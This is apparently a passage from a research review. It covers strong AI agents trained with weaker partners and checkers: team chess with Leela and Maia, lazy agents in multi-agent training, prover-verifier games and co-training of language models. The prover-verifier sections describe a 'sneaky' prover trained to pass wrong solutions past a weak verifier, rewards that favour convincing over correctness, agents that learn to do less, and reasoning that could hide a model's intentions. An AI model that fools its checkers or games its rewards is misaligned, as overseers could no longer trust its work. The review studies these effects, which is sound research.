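The fall from 75.0% to 74.4% is a difference of only three problems, so it is weak evidence that laziness made the team worse. The change in who did the work is much clearer. The instruction made the reasoning agent contribute more, which suggests that part of the change was in its default behaviour and that it kept some of the skill. But it was still less influential than before training.

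Zhang and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training formula, which divides the learning signal from each conversation by the number of turns. If two conversations reach the same correct answer, one in two turns and the other in six, each turn in the shorter one receives three times as much weight. Conversations with blank or repetitive replies tend to be shorter, so training reinforces those replies more strongly.

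This explanation works well for correct answers. For wrong answers, the same division should increase the penalty on each turn of a short conversation, although the researchers argue that the penalty shrinks. The formula is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, and removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it.

The full method also rewards messages that influence what comes next and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The gain of four percentage points over ordinary training comes from all these changes together. Since the two agents were equally capable, the experiment also shows that an agent can learn to do less without a weaker partner. This is another reason to train a second copy of a model with a strong partner for comparison.

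## Giving up playing strength to suit a weaker teammate

Hamade and colleagues ran the most direct test in games of whether a strong agent gives up skill to suit a weaker partner. They retrained the chess engine Leela on games in which it shared a side with a much weaker engine, then tested it both with that teammate and in ordinary chess. Leela was already far stronger than its partner when the retraining began, whereas most of the agents in the last two sections started training with no skill to lose.

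### Sharing a side with a weaker player

Leela learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its weak teammate, Maia, learned to predict the moves that people make, including their mistakes. *Chessformer* (2026) describes the original Maia as a set of networks that each model players in one rating range. Researchers can therefore choose how weak a teammate to use.

In the coin-toss format, the strong player can't rely on finishing its plans. If a plan needs three more accurate moves, the strong player has a one in eight chance of getting to make all three. A quieter move with several good continuations may be better, because Maia is more likely to find one of them.

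In hand and brain, the strong player has to name a type of piece that Maia will move well. Suppose the best move is with a knight and would give the team a 60% chance of winning. Maia finds it 40% of the time, and otherwise plays a knight move that leaves the team with a 30% chance. Naming the knight is then worth

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%

If every rook move leaves the team with a 50% chance of winning, the strong player should name the rook when playing with a weak teammate, even though a strong teammate would do better with the knight.

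A grandmaster such as Hikaru Nakamura, who gives up playing strength on purpose to suit a weaker teammate, can stop doing so in the next game, but an engine may not be able to if its weights have changed.

### Three agents built for a weak teammate

Hamade and colleagues built three agents. Two of them, the expector and the tree agent, allow for a weak teammate while they play. The tree agent does this by including the weak players' likely moves in its search through future positions.

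The attuned agent is a copy of Leela whose weights were retrained to allow for its weaker partner, Maia. Maia's weights stayed fixed, so this was co-training with a frozen partner.

The researchers also trained a variant only on the moves that Leela made in the team games. It kept more of its ordinary strength than the attuned agent but helped its team less. Learning from Maia's moves therefore seems to have both weakened the attuned agent and made it a better teammate. Those moves may have taught it what Maia was likely to do next, while also making it more likely to play similar moves itself.

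### Better in a team, much worse alone

The researchers paired each agent with Maia and had the pair play against Leela and an identical Maia. All three agents beat Leela's team, but in ordinary chess against Leela, with no teammates, they won between 0.5% and 14% of the points.

The standard chess rating formula makes these scores easier to compare. A player who takes a share *s* of the points against an opponent is ahead by about

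400 × log₁₀[s / (1 − s)]

rating points, or behind if the result is negative.

| Result against Leela | Share of points | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| Expector's team, coin toss | 66.5% | +119 |
| Attuned agent's team, hand and brain | 55% | +35 |
| Expector alone | 14% | −315 |
| Attuned agent alone | 12.5% | −338 |
| Lowest score by any of the agents alone | 0.5% | −920 |

In another of the researchers' tables, the attuned agent's score in hand and brain is 56%, which makes little difference. The team gains are hard to compare directly with the solo losses, which look much larger, because Maia makes about half of a team's moves in the coin-toss format and chooses every final move in hand and brain. This limits how much a better strong player can change the result.

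The expector scores low when playing alone because it assumes a weak partner, not because it has lost skill. The attuned agent has no such assumption to remove, so its low score counts as capability regression unless someone shows that its strength can be recovered.

### Where the extra points came from

The expector's move-by-move results show how a team can gain when its stronger player plays less well. On average, the expector's moves lost 0.21 percentage points more winning chance than Leela's, but its partner Maia's moves lost 0.84 points less than those of Leela's partner Maia. Since the coin gives each teammate about half the moves, the expector's team lost about 0.32 points less per move than Leela's team. Over 50 moves a side, this adds up to about 16 points, close to the team's actual lead of 16.5 points over an even score.

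Some of those 0.84 points came from the expector luring the opposing Maia into errors, not from helping its own. Hamade and colleagues measured the two effects separately and found that the attuned agent did not measurably help its own teammate over the short range.

This weakens the case for calling the attuned agent's change "accommodation". The change raised the team's result, which is one of the two conditions, but some of that rise depended on the other team having a weak player. The traps would not work against two strong opponents, or in a task with no opponent, such as cooking soup together. The agent might still have helped its teammate in ways that took longer to show, such as steering towards kinds of position that Maia plays well, which a short-range measure would miss.

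Playing at the partner's level is not enough to make a good teammate either. Using Maia itself in the strong player's role did not work. The attuned agent is also weaker than Leela, but its lower strength alone cannot explain why its team did better.

Extra strength can be just as unhelpful. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) teamed Maia with a version of Leela of about the same strength against the engine Stockfish. When the two suggested different moves, a third program, the manager, chose one. The scores below count a draw as half a win.

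| Who chose between the two suggestions | Team's score |
|---|---|
| Nobody: Maia played alone | 0.400 |
| A strong engine looking one move ahead | 0.478 |
| The same engine searching deeper, best result | 0.501 |
| A network trained on this team's results | 0.544 |
| A program that simulated both teammates and the opponent | 0.799 |

At its deepest search, the strong engine would have scored 0.942 playing its own moves, but as a manager it did only slightly better than when it searched one move ahead. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although weaker players would be doing so. The trained network was not given the rules of chess and could not see the suggested moves, but it learned which teammate to rely on in different kinds of position.

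The trained manager lost this advantage when the teammates were less evenly matched. With a somewhat stronger Leela on the team, it beat Leela playing alone, but the strong engine did better. With larger gaps, neither manager beat Leela alone. The simulating program still did, so even a much weaker teammate sometimes had the better move, though the other managers could not identify those cases. The teammates' weights never changed in this study, so it is evidence about why strong play can suit a weak teammate badly, but not about whether agents lose skill.

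### A different weak partner

Hamade and colleagues changed the teammate to test whether the attuned agent had learned to play with weak players in general or with one particular Maia. Agents built for a stronger Maia also suited a weaker one, but agents built for the weaker Maia often failed with the stronger one. This may be because an agent used to a very weak player gives up good moves that a better teammate could have followed up, and sets traps that a better opponent avoids.

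Changing the teammate's style hurt performance more. The attuned agent lost to Leela's team when paired with the other weak engine mentioned earlier, so it had adapted more to Maia's style than to Maia's level. Self-play Hanabi agents also do badly with unfamiliar partners, but the attuned agent had also become much weaker on its own.

Maia imitates people, but none of these tests included human players. Human teammates might differ from Maia as much as the other weak engine did, and they would differ from one another. They might also adapt to the agent, as people did in Overcooked when they learned to keep out of a self-play agent's way.

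People can find it hard to work with an engine in hand and brain even when it plays like a person. In Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, eight club players, from beginner to advanced, shared a side with a Maia of intermediate strength. On each turn the person chose which role to take. Most felt that the team was not cohesive, because the engine's moves did not match their intentions, it gave them no feedback, and choosing a role every turn was tiring. Some took an unexpected move as a sign that the engine had seen something they had missed. An agent that deliberately chooses an easier move could similarly confuse its teammate, who may look for a deeper purpose that isn't there.

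Yang's group was very small, and the engine was weaker than some of the players. Nobody has yet published a test of the skill-compatible agents with human teammates.

### Whether the lost strength could return

Nobody has tested whether the attuned agent would regain Leela's strength with further training on ordinary chess. If it recovered after a few games, most of Leela's knowledge must have survived the retraining, but if it needed nearly as much training as Leela originally had, that knowledge was probably gone.

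The closest evidence comes from the University of Toronto group that developed the skill-compatible agents. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a single network that imitates players at eleven skill levels. A setting selects the level without changing the network's weights. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 made a serious mistake at the lowest level but found the best move at higher levels.

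To check whether the network still represented the information needed for the better move, they trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from its internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the setting. A classifier trained at one setting also worked well at the others.

The network therefore represented the threats even at the lowest level, including when it chose moves that didn't address them. To test whether it could respond to them, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move and contains 8.2% of the weights. They trained a separate version of this layer for each concept.

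| Level setting | Best moves before | Best moves after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% |

Most of the improvement at the low levels remained even when the researchers trained the layer only on the network's activity at the highest level, so the layer could not simply have memorised how to correct a beginner. However, a layer trained for one concept was much less useful for others, which means a single layer does not restore strong play everywhere.

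A second method strengthened the internal signals linked to the relevant concept, without changing any weights. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest level from 14.4% to 42.7%. Strengthening random signals raised it only to 16.3%.

An agent can thus play badly while keeping nearly everything it needs to play well. It is uncertain whether this applies to the attuned agent. Maia-2 learned to play at all eleven levels, and the test used only positions that it solved at a higher setting. The attuned agent has no setting for full strength, and its retraining may have overwritten knowledge throughout the network. Running the same classifiers on the attuned agent and the original Leela would be a sensible way to check.

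### Helping human teammates in Honor of Kings

A team at the Chinese company Tencent retrained a strong agent to support people, and took steps to preserve its original skill. The agent played Honor of Kings, in which two teams of five fight for resources and try to destroy the crystal in the other team's base. An earlier study, *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), noted that the best agents fought better than the top 1% of players but followed long-term plans quite unlike human ones, and did not do well in teams with people.

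*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 30 experienced players about what they wanted from a game. The most popular answer was a high personal score for their contribution, ahead of winning. The players also wanted to take part in more fights, have more highlights such as double kills, and collect more resources.

The researchers started with Wukong, an agent trained only to win with other agents, and retrained it in two stages:

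1. They froze Wukong and had it play alongside a model of a human player. A separate network learned to predict how far this player would achieve those goals with Wukong's ordinary play.
2. They then trained Wukong for 40 hours to keep winning and to help the player do better than predicted.

The second part of its reward depends on the player's gain:

gain = player's result with the new agent − predicted result with the old agent

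Subtracting the prediction stops the agent from earning credit for things the player would have done anyway. To show why this matters, the researchers also trained an agent that earned the player's whole reward. It followed its human teammate around for the entire game and won far fewer games, so they did not try it with people. This is a clear case of a strong agent playing below its ability, but the cause was a badly chosen reward rather than a partner's lack of skill.

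Even with the better reward, training only in games with the human model reduced the agent's original ability to win. The researchers therefore made half of the training games agent-only. They also gave the network an extra input, called a task gate, which indicates whether to support a person or play normally, so that it could learn to act differently in each case.

The 30 players then each played 20 games with four agents as teammates, without knowing which kind they had. Half of the players were in the top 1% and half in the top 30%.

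| Average result | Top 1%, original agent | Top 1%, retrained agent | Top 30%, original agent | Top 30%, retrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Personal score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Share of fights joined | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources collected | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Player's overall rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

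The less skilled players did better on all four personal goals with the retrained agent than the top players had with the original. Both groups strongly preferred the retrained agent, although they won slightly less often with it.

There are too few human games to establish how much retraining lowered the win rate. If each player had the two kinds of agent equally often, each column represents 150 games. Combining the groups gives 43% wins with the original agent and 38% with the retrained one, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error. But Gao and colleagues also saw a slight fall in win rate in simulated tests of 10,000 games per agent, and the fall grew when they gave the human's goals more weight in training. Retraining therefore probably does lower the win rate slightly.

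The retrained agent's support lowers the team's shared result, so it counts as accommodation only if that result includes the human player's own goals. The same was true of the robot arm that gave up a point to avoid overruling a person. Including those goals seems reasonable in a game that people play for fun, but it would be harder to defend in surgery, where a human teammate's enjoyment should matter little compared with the outcome.

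In another test, the support turned on only when the agent estimated that the team was doing well. Raising the threshold for that estimate produced more wins and less help. A designer can therefore choose the balance without further training, but the agent's choice then depends on the state of the game rather than its teammate's skill.

The study is limited as evidence about playing down because its human model played at about the level of the top 1%, so the agent was not training with a weak partner. Every test also included a person or the human model, so we can't tell whether the agent still played at Wukong's full strength in a team of agents with the gate set to normal play. Mixing in ordinary games is still worth trying as a precaution with an agent like the attuned one, since Leela could have practised ordinary chess between its games with Maia.

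### How far the best teammate can be from the best player

The trade-off can be much larger than in either game. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* that the best agent to hand decisions to can be an arbitrarily better teammate than the agent that performs best alone. In their model, a person and a program see different information. Based on what they see, the person either decides alone or hands the decision to the program without checking its choice.

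Suppose a program has to set the most a traveller should pay for a flight. For a personal trip, the right limit is $100 in a quiet week and $200 in a busy one. For a business trip, it is always $1,000. The traveller knows the kind of trip but not whether the week is busy, while the program is told only whether the week is busy. All four combinations are equally likely, and the penalty is the square of the difference between the chosen limit and the right one.

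| | Limit in a quiet week | Limit in a busy week | Average cost when the program decides alone | Average cost for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best program working alone | $550 | $600 | 181,250 | 1,250 |
| Best program for the team | $100 | $200 | 362,500 | 0 |

The program that performs best on its own has to compromise between personal and business trips, so the traveller never uses it. The traveller correctly sets $1,000 for business trips but guesses $150 for personal ones, which is always off by $50. The other program is twice as bad on its own, but it gets personal trips exactly right, and the traveller handles business trips.

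The flight program gives up something that its partner never needs from it. The attuned chess agent might need what it gave up, because a coin toss could leave it with a difficult position at any time. The flight program's advantage depends on the traveller continuing to recognise business trips. If a new user hands over every decision, the program that was best for the old team will make the larger mistakes.

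Finding the best program for a team is computationally hard in general, so designers may have to improve one gradually by watching when people use it and retraining it for those cases. In simulations by Greenwood and colleagues, this process often produced a good teammate, though not always the best one. Each round stops training the program on cases where people don't use it, which gives them even less reason to try it there.

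## Training a strong model to satisfy a weaker checker

In team chess the weaker partner makes some of the moves, but a weaker partner can also be a checker, which does none of the work and only decides whether to accept it. A student who has to convince a marker writes out steps that an expert would skip. If training rewards a strong language model for convincing a weak one, its solutions may become simpler too. Developers have reason to want this because people may soon have to check the work of models that are better at a task than they are.

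### How prover-verifier training works

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a game between a powerful, untrusted *prover* and a limited, trusted *verifier*. The prover argues for an answer whether or not the answer is right, so its messages are useful only as far as the verifier can check them. The paper proves that the game has bad solutions if the prover must choose its strategy first.

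Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, therefore based their method on a version in which the verifier goes first. It has to settle on a way of judging solutions that will hold up when the prover looks for weaknesses. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the prover's initial training had used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. The problems were school mathematics with known answers. Training went in rounds:

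1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some right and some wrong, and the verifier learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The verifier's weights stay fixed while the prover learns by reinforcement learning. Its instructions give it one of two roles at random. In the *helpful* role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the *sneaky* role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
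3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples. Both models return to their initial weights, and the next round begins.

The sneaky role makes the verifier harder to fool, because a trick that worked in one round becomes a training example in the next.

Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, with the solution itself included in the average. The reward is

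R = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role

R = −V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not

R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong.

This formula often rewards convincing the verifier more than being right. In the helpful role, a correct solution with a below-average score earns −1, while a wrong one that scores 0.5 above average earns −0.5. This directly discourages the prover from using a correct method that the verifier can't follow. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed so much in style that the verifier could tell them apart that way instead of looking for mistakes.

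### The legibility tax

For comparison, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes training the same prover only to get the right answer. The prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and were eventually almost unintelligible. The researchers asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were valid, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. People made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

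After prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. The prover solved more problems than the starting model but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*.

OpenAI reports that the prover's accuracy improved half as much as it did with training for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness, a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points. If both accounts are right, the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

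One of OpenAI's examples shows how the writing changed. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model finds the father's age in two short sentences, one for each multiplication. After five rounds of training, the prover adds sentences that don't help a strong reader. It starts with a step to calculate Aliya's age, which the problem states, and then introduces each multiplication before carrying it out.

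The prover gained less accuracy than it could have, but it ended up more accurate than it began, so the tax is not capability regression. The accuracy figures count only the prover's final answers, so they measure its solo strength. Within a round, the helpful prover's accuracy rose and then fell. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that, because the helpful and sneaky provers share one set of weights, practice at making mistakes may have made the helpful prover less accurate. If so, the weak verifier would not be the direct cause of the fall.

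It is also unclear whether the simpler writing is accommodation, which would disappear with a stronger reader. The prover trained with only one verifier in each round, so it had no reason to learn to write differently for other readers, and nobody tested whether it would.

The size of the tax also depends on when training stops. An earlier version of the model trained for correctness would have been less accurate and more readable, so the gap between the two methods would have been smaller. Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

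### How weak the checker can be

Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute gave similar results in training. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced provers whose solutions were inaccurate and hard to read. On the problem about Shawna's father, one of these provers repeatedly wrote that it would define "useful concepts", started counting dollars instead of years, and answered 385.

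When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were again hard to read. The verifier also did not become harder to fool from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. An equally strong verifier may also be able to follow solutions that people can't, so training against it would do little to make the prover write more simply.

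Training with the smallest verifier did not produce the simplest solutions, so a weaker checker does not always lead to simpler work. When a verifier can barely tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, its scores contain little information about correctness, and the prover learns whatever raises those scores.

These comparisons may partly reflect the training settings. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new training examples for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, then used the same mix for the other sizes. The smallest and largest verifiers might have done better with a mix tuned for them, although the researchers suspect that the problem is real. The human ratings for the equal-sized verifier came from a pilot study of ten people who saw the rounds in order, so practice or tiredness could have affected their judgements.

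### Weak readers that cost little or nothing

Training with a weaker model can also raise accuracy. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off solutions from a model with 7 billion weights partway through. They rewarded the larger model when a frozen model with 3 billion weights could finish the solutions correctly. The table compares this with training for correct answers alone.

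| Model and test | Correct answers only | With the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, school mathematics | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen, competition problems (MATH-500) | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen, harder competition problems (AIME 2024) | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama, MATH-500, most common of 64 answers | 59.8% | 63.4% |

The second row is weak evidence of a gain, because Lee and colleagues report 76.8% for ordinary training in another comparison. The Llama model, which had 8 billion weights, became less accurate on a single attempt but more accurate when the researchers took its most common answer over several attempts. Its weaker partner seems to have made it more consistent but less accurate on average.

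The choice of partner affected the result, but a weaker partner was not necessarily worse. The Qwen model reached 77.6% on MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen partner, 77.0% with a 3-billion-parameter one, and 74.0% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama partner. In team chess, too, changing the weak partner's style did more harm than changing its skill level.

This partner had to continue the solution, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' verifier only scored it. A sound first half helps whichever model finishes the problem, so the reward for helping the partner may also have taught the stronger model to reason better.

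Training a model to write more readable text can also cause little loss in performance when no weaker partner is involved. In an experiment reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), developers rewarded a model for keeping its reasoning in one language instead of mixing several. Its mathematics scores stayed about the same and its coding scores fell slightly.

Strong models without such training vary widely in how much their reasoning helps weak ones. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the opening parts of solutions by 12 larger ones and checked whether the small models could reach the right answer. Reasoning from the more accurate large models tended to help less, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the four most accurate,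 ranked first, so a model can be good at both. Because the models differed in many other ways, the correlation doesn't show that making one of them more readable would lower its accuracy. Roytburg and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off is inevitable or arises because developers have not trained models for both accuracy and readability.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee tried to remove the tax by dividing the prover's work between two models. They trained a *solver* only to get correct answers and then froze its weights. A *translator* learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that they would convince a weaker verifier, without changing the final answers. As before, a sneaky version argued for wrong answers.

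The solver and translator were both Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights, and the verifier had 1.5 billion weights. The next table shows accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The solver and translator together were almost as accurate as the solver alone, while ordinary prover-verifier training scored almost 35 points below the solver. The first result follows largely from the design, because the translator only had to copy the solver's final answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Making the solutions easier to check was the harder task, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

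One of their examples gives reason for doubt. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the translator calculated 126 for today and added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, its solution was shorter and tidier and still correct, but it went straight from 126 to 168 without showing the addition, a step that would help a checker. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, but the reward for faithfulness covers only the final answer, so it does nothing to prevent skipped steps.

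The ordinary prover may also have done badly because it had to write its proof straight away, while the translator started from a complete solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the tax, and they propose letting the ordinary prover reason before it writes the proof. If that closed most of the gap, a second model would be unnecessary.

### One output with two purposes

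In ordinary prover-verifier training, the prover works out the answer in the same text that the verifier reads. Some steps, such as solving the problem a second way to check the first, may help the prover but confuse the verifier. Leaving them out makes the solution easier to follow but may make the answer less reliable. The legibility tax may therefore come partly from using one text both to find the answer and to explain it, and not only from the verifier's weakness. Kirchner and colleagues raised this possibility, suggested using a separate translator, and warned that their estimate of the tax might be too pessimistic.

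An experiment with human readers also suggests that the best text for training a model is not the easiest for people to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four models on several kinds of written reasoning. Three of the four were most accurate when trained on raw reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which readers found the hardest to follow. Short, correct steps generated by an algorithm were the easiest to follow but improved accuracy least. Bhambri and colleagues recommend writing separate explanations for users.

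Some models may already separate the two without a translator. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and some other models often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. The LessWrong forum post *r1 cot illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the experiment with a different provider, and a commenter also had difficulty reproducing the result for R1. The amount of garbled text may therefore depend on how the model is run.

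A drawback of separating the texts is that a translated proof can be valid even if the solver reasoned differently. The proof therefore helps a reader check the answer, but not how the solver reached it or what its motives were. But Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the reasoning itself to look good could teach a model to hide its intentions.

A strong agent can use this kind of separation only if its partner receives an account of the work rather than the work itself. In team chess, both teammates play from the same position, so the strong player can't make one move for its own plans and an easier one for its teammate. It can still judge the position separately from choosing a move, as the expector does but the retrained attuned agent does not.

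## Training language models of unequal strength together

In prover-verifier training, the weaker model only judges the stronger model's work. Researchers have also trained strong and weak language models on the same problems, with each learning from the other's output. The same pairing can leave the stronger model worse than it was at the start or better than it would have become alone, depending on how it uses the weaker model's output.

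These models share data or rewards during training but do not play together. Each solves every problem by itself, so the two need no convention for coordinating, and neither can leave the work to the other as lazy agents do. The results are therefore evidence about capability more than about conventions. One advantage over most of the game studies is that the researchers tested each model alone after training.

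### Sharing checked answers

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem, a program marked every answer right or wrong, and both models learned from all sixteen answers. Afterwards each model took seven mathematics tests alone.

One pair was Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Both have 4 billion weights, but the Instruct model has had further training and was much better at the start, averaging 78.9% on the tests. Its average fell to 69.1% after naive sharing, in which the two models pooled their answers. It rose to 79.9% when the model trained alone on twice as many of its own answers, and to 81.8% when it learned from the same weaker partner using the researchers' method, HACPO.

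The fall to 69.1% looks like capability regression, because the model was already strong, its weights changed, and it scored lower even when tested without its partner. The copy that trained alone did not get worse, so further training by itself does not explain the drop. But nobody checked whether a prompt or a little retraining would restore the lost skill.

The loss was also uneven, and testing only on easy problems would have missed it. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the Instruct model scored 93.6% both before and after naive sharing. But its score fell from 69.6% to 54.7% on the 2025 AIME, a hard math competition, and from 72.2% to 55.2% on a set of olympiad problems.

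Naive sharing also lowered the weaker model's average, from 63.5% to 58.3%, even though its partner was far better. The cause may therefore be a mismatch between the two models, and not only the stronger model learning the weaker one's faults.

### The four corrections in HACPO

HACPO changes how each model learns from its partner's answers in four ways.

An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. Suppose the stronger model gets 80% of its answers right and the weaker one 40%. If both use the pooled average of 0.6 as their baseline, the stronger model's answers score 0.2 above the baseline on average, so training tends to reinforce whatever that model usually does. The weaker model's answers score 0.2 below it on average, so training tends to push that model away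 from its own way of writing.

HACPO adjusts for this with a *capability ratio*:

ω = P(learner) / P(author)

P is the share of answers that a model got right in the current batch of problems, and the author is the model that wrote the answer. The baseline is the average of ω × reward over all the answers to the problem. For the stronger model, ω is 1 for its own answers and 2 for its partner's, so a typical baseline is

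(0.8 + 2 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.8

For the weaker model, it is (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.4. Each model now has to beat its own average.

This adjustment is correct only on average over many problems. If the weaker model solves a problem in all eight attempts and the stronger model solves it in seven of eight, the stronger model's baseline is (7 + 2 × 8) / 16, or 1.44. The highest possible reward is 1, so training would penalize even the stronger model's correct answers.

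The second correction multiplies the training signal from a partner's answer by P(author) / P(learner). In the example, this halves the signal the stronger model gets from its partner's answers and doubles the signal the weaker model gets.

HACPO also gives less weight to answers that the learner would be unlikely to write itself. It divides the probability that the learner gives an answer by the probability that the author gave it, averaged per token (a word or part of a word). If this ratio, *s*, is below 1, the answer's weight becomes

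s × s^α

where α sets how strong the discount is. When a model with 1.7 billion weights learned from one with 4 billion, *s* averaged about 0.90. The weight was then about 0.8 with α = 1, and would have been about 0.64 with α = 3. A ratio of 0.90 looks close to 1, but it applies to every token. Over an answer of 700 tokens, it makes the learner less likely than the author to write the whole answer by a factor of more than 10³⁰.

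The last correction ignores a partner's answer if *s* is below a limit. The limit rises with each update on the same batch, for instance from 0.8 to 0.825. Training also ignores more of the learner's own answers in later updates, so without the rising limit the partner's answers could dominate those updates.

### Was the partner too weak or too different?

The table shows average scores for four models, one of which trained with two different partners. "Alone" means training with double samples.

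| Model tested | Partner | Before | Alone | Naive sharing | HACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B Instruct | Weaker: Qwen 4B | 78.9% | 79.9% | 69.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 4B | Stronger: Qwen 4B Instruct | 63.5% | 69.1% | 58.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen 8B Base | Weaker: Qwen 4B Base | 44.1% | 59.5% | 58.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen 1.7B Base | Stronger: Qwen 4B Base | 33.8% | 46.5% | 42.5% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 1.7B Base | Weaker: Llama 1B | 33.8% | 46.5% | 40.7% | 49.6% |

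The last two rows are the most useful because they pair the same model with a stronger partner and a weaker one. Compared with training alone, naive sharing lowered the model's score by 4.0 points with the stronger partner and 5.8 with the weaker one, while HACPO raised it by about 3 points with either. The partner's weakness may explain the extra 1.8 points lost in naive sharing, but the weaker partner also came from another model family, so its writing style probably differed more from the model's own.

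Only the two models in the first pair fell far below their starting scores under naive sharing. The models labelled "Base" had not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length, and had so much to learn that even a poor method improved them. The Instruct model had little to gain, since training alone added only one point. Of the models in this study, it is the most like an expert that takes on a weaker partner.

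Some of the published figures for naive sharing need caution. The 4-billion-weight Base model has identical scores on all seven tests with two partners, and on four tests with a third. Separate training runs would be unlikely to agree so exactly, so the table leaves that model out, and its results should not count as several independent confirmations.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the corrections one at a time, using the 1.7-billion and 4-billion Base models, and the results again point towards mismatch. Without the adjusted baseline, the stronger model's average fell from 60.1% to 58.6%. Without the correction that makes it learn less from a weaker partner, its average was almost unchanged at 60.0%. The weaker model lost about 3 points in each case. Removing the extra discount for unfamiliar answers lowered the stronger model's MATH-500 score from 79.2% to 75.6%.

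The stronger model therefore didn't need to value its partner's answers less because the partner was weak. A suitable baseline and a discount for unfamiliar text helped it more. In the pair with 4 and 8 billion weights, however, the same discount raised either model's score by at most 1.4 points, and the researchers did not run these comparisons on the Instruct model, which naive sharing had hurt most. A more direct test would pair two equally skilled models from different families and let them share naively. If both got worse, the cause could not be a weaker partner.

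A weaker partner can also do better than the stronger one on some problems. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher success rate than the 4-billion-parameter one on 627 of 7,424 training problems, or 8.4%. Some of these cases must be luck, because each model had only a few attempts at each problem. But on some problems only the weaker model produced correct answers, which the stronger model could then learn from.

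HACPO's gains were measured over five training runs for the 1.7-billion and 4-billion pair, but over only one for the Instruct model. Across the five runs, the stronger model averaged 79.9% on MATH-500 with HACPO and 77.0% when trained alone with twice as many samples (p = 0.009). The Instruct model gained 1.9 points, but more than a third of that gain came from one 40-problem test, on which it solved two more problems.

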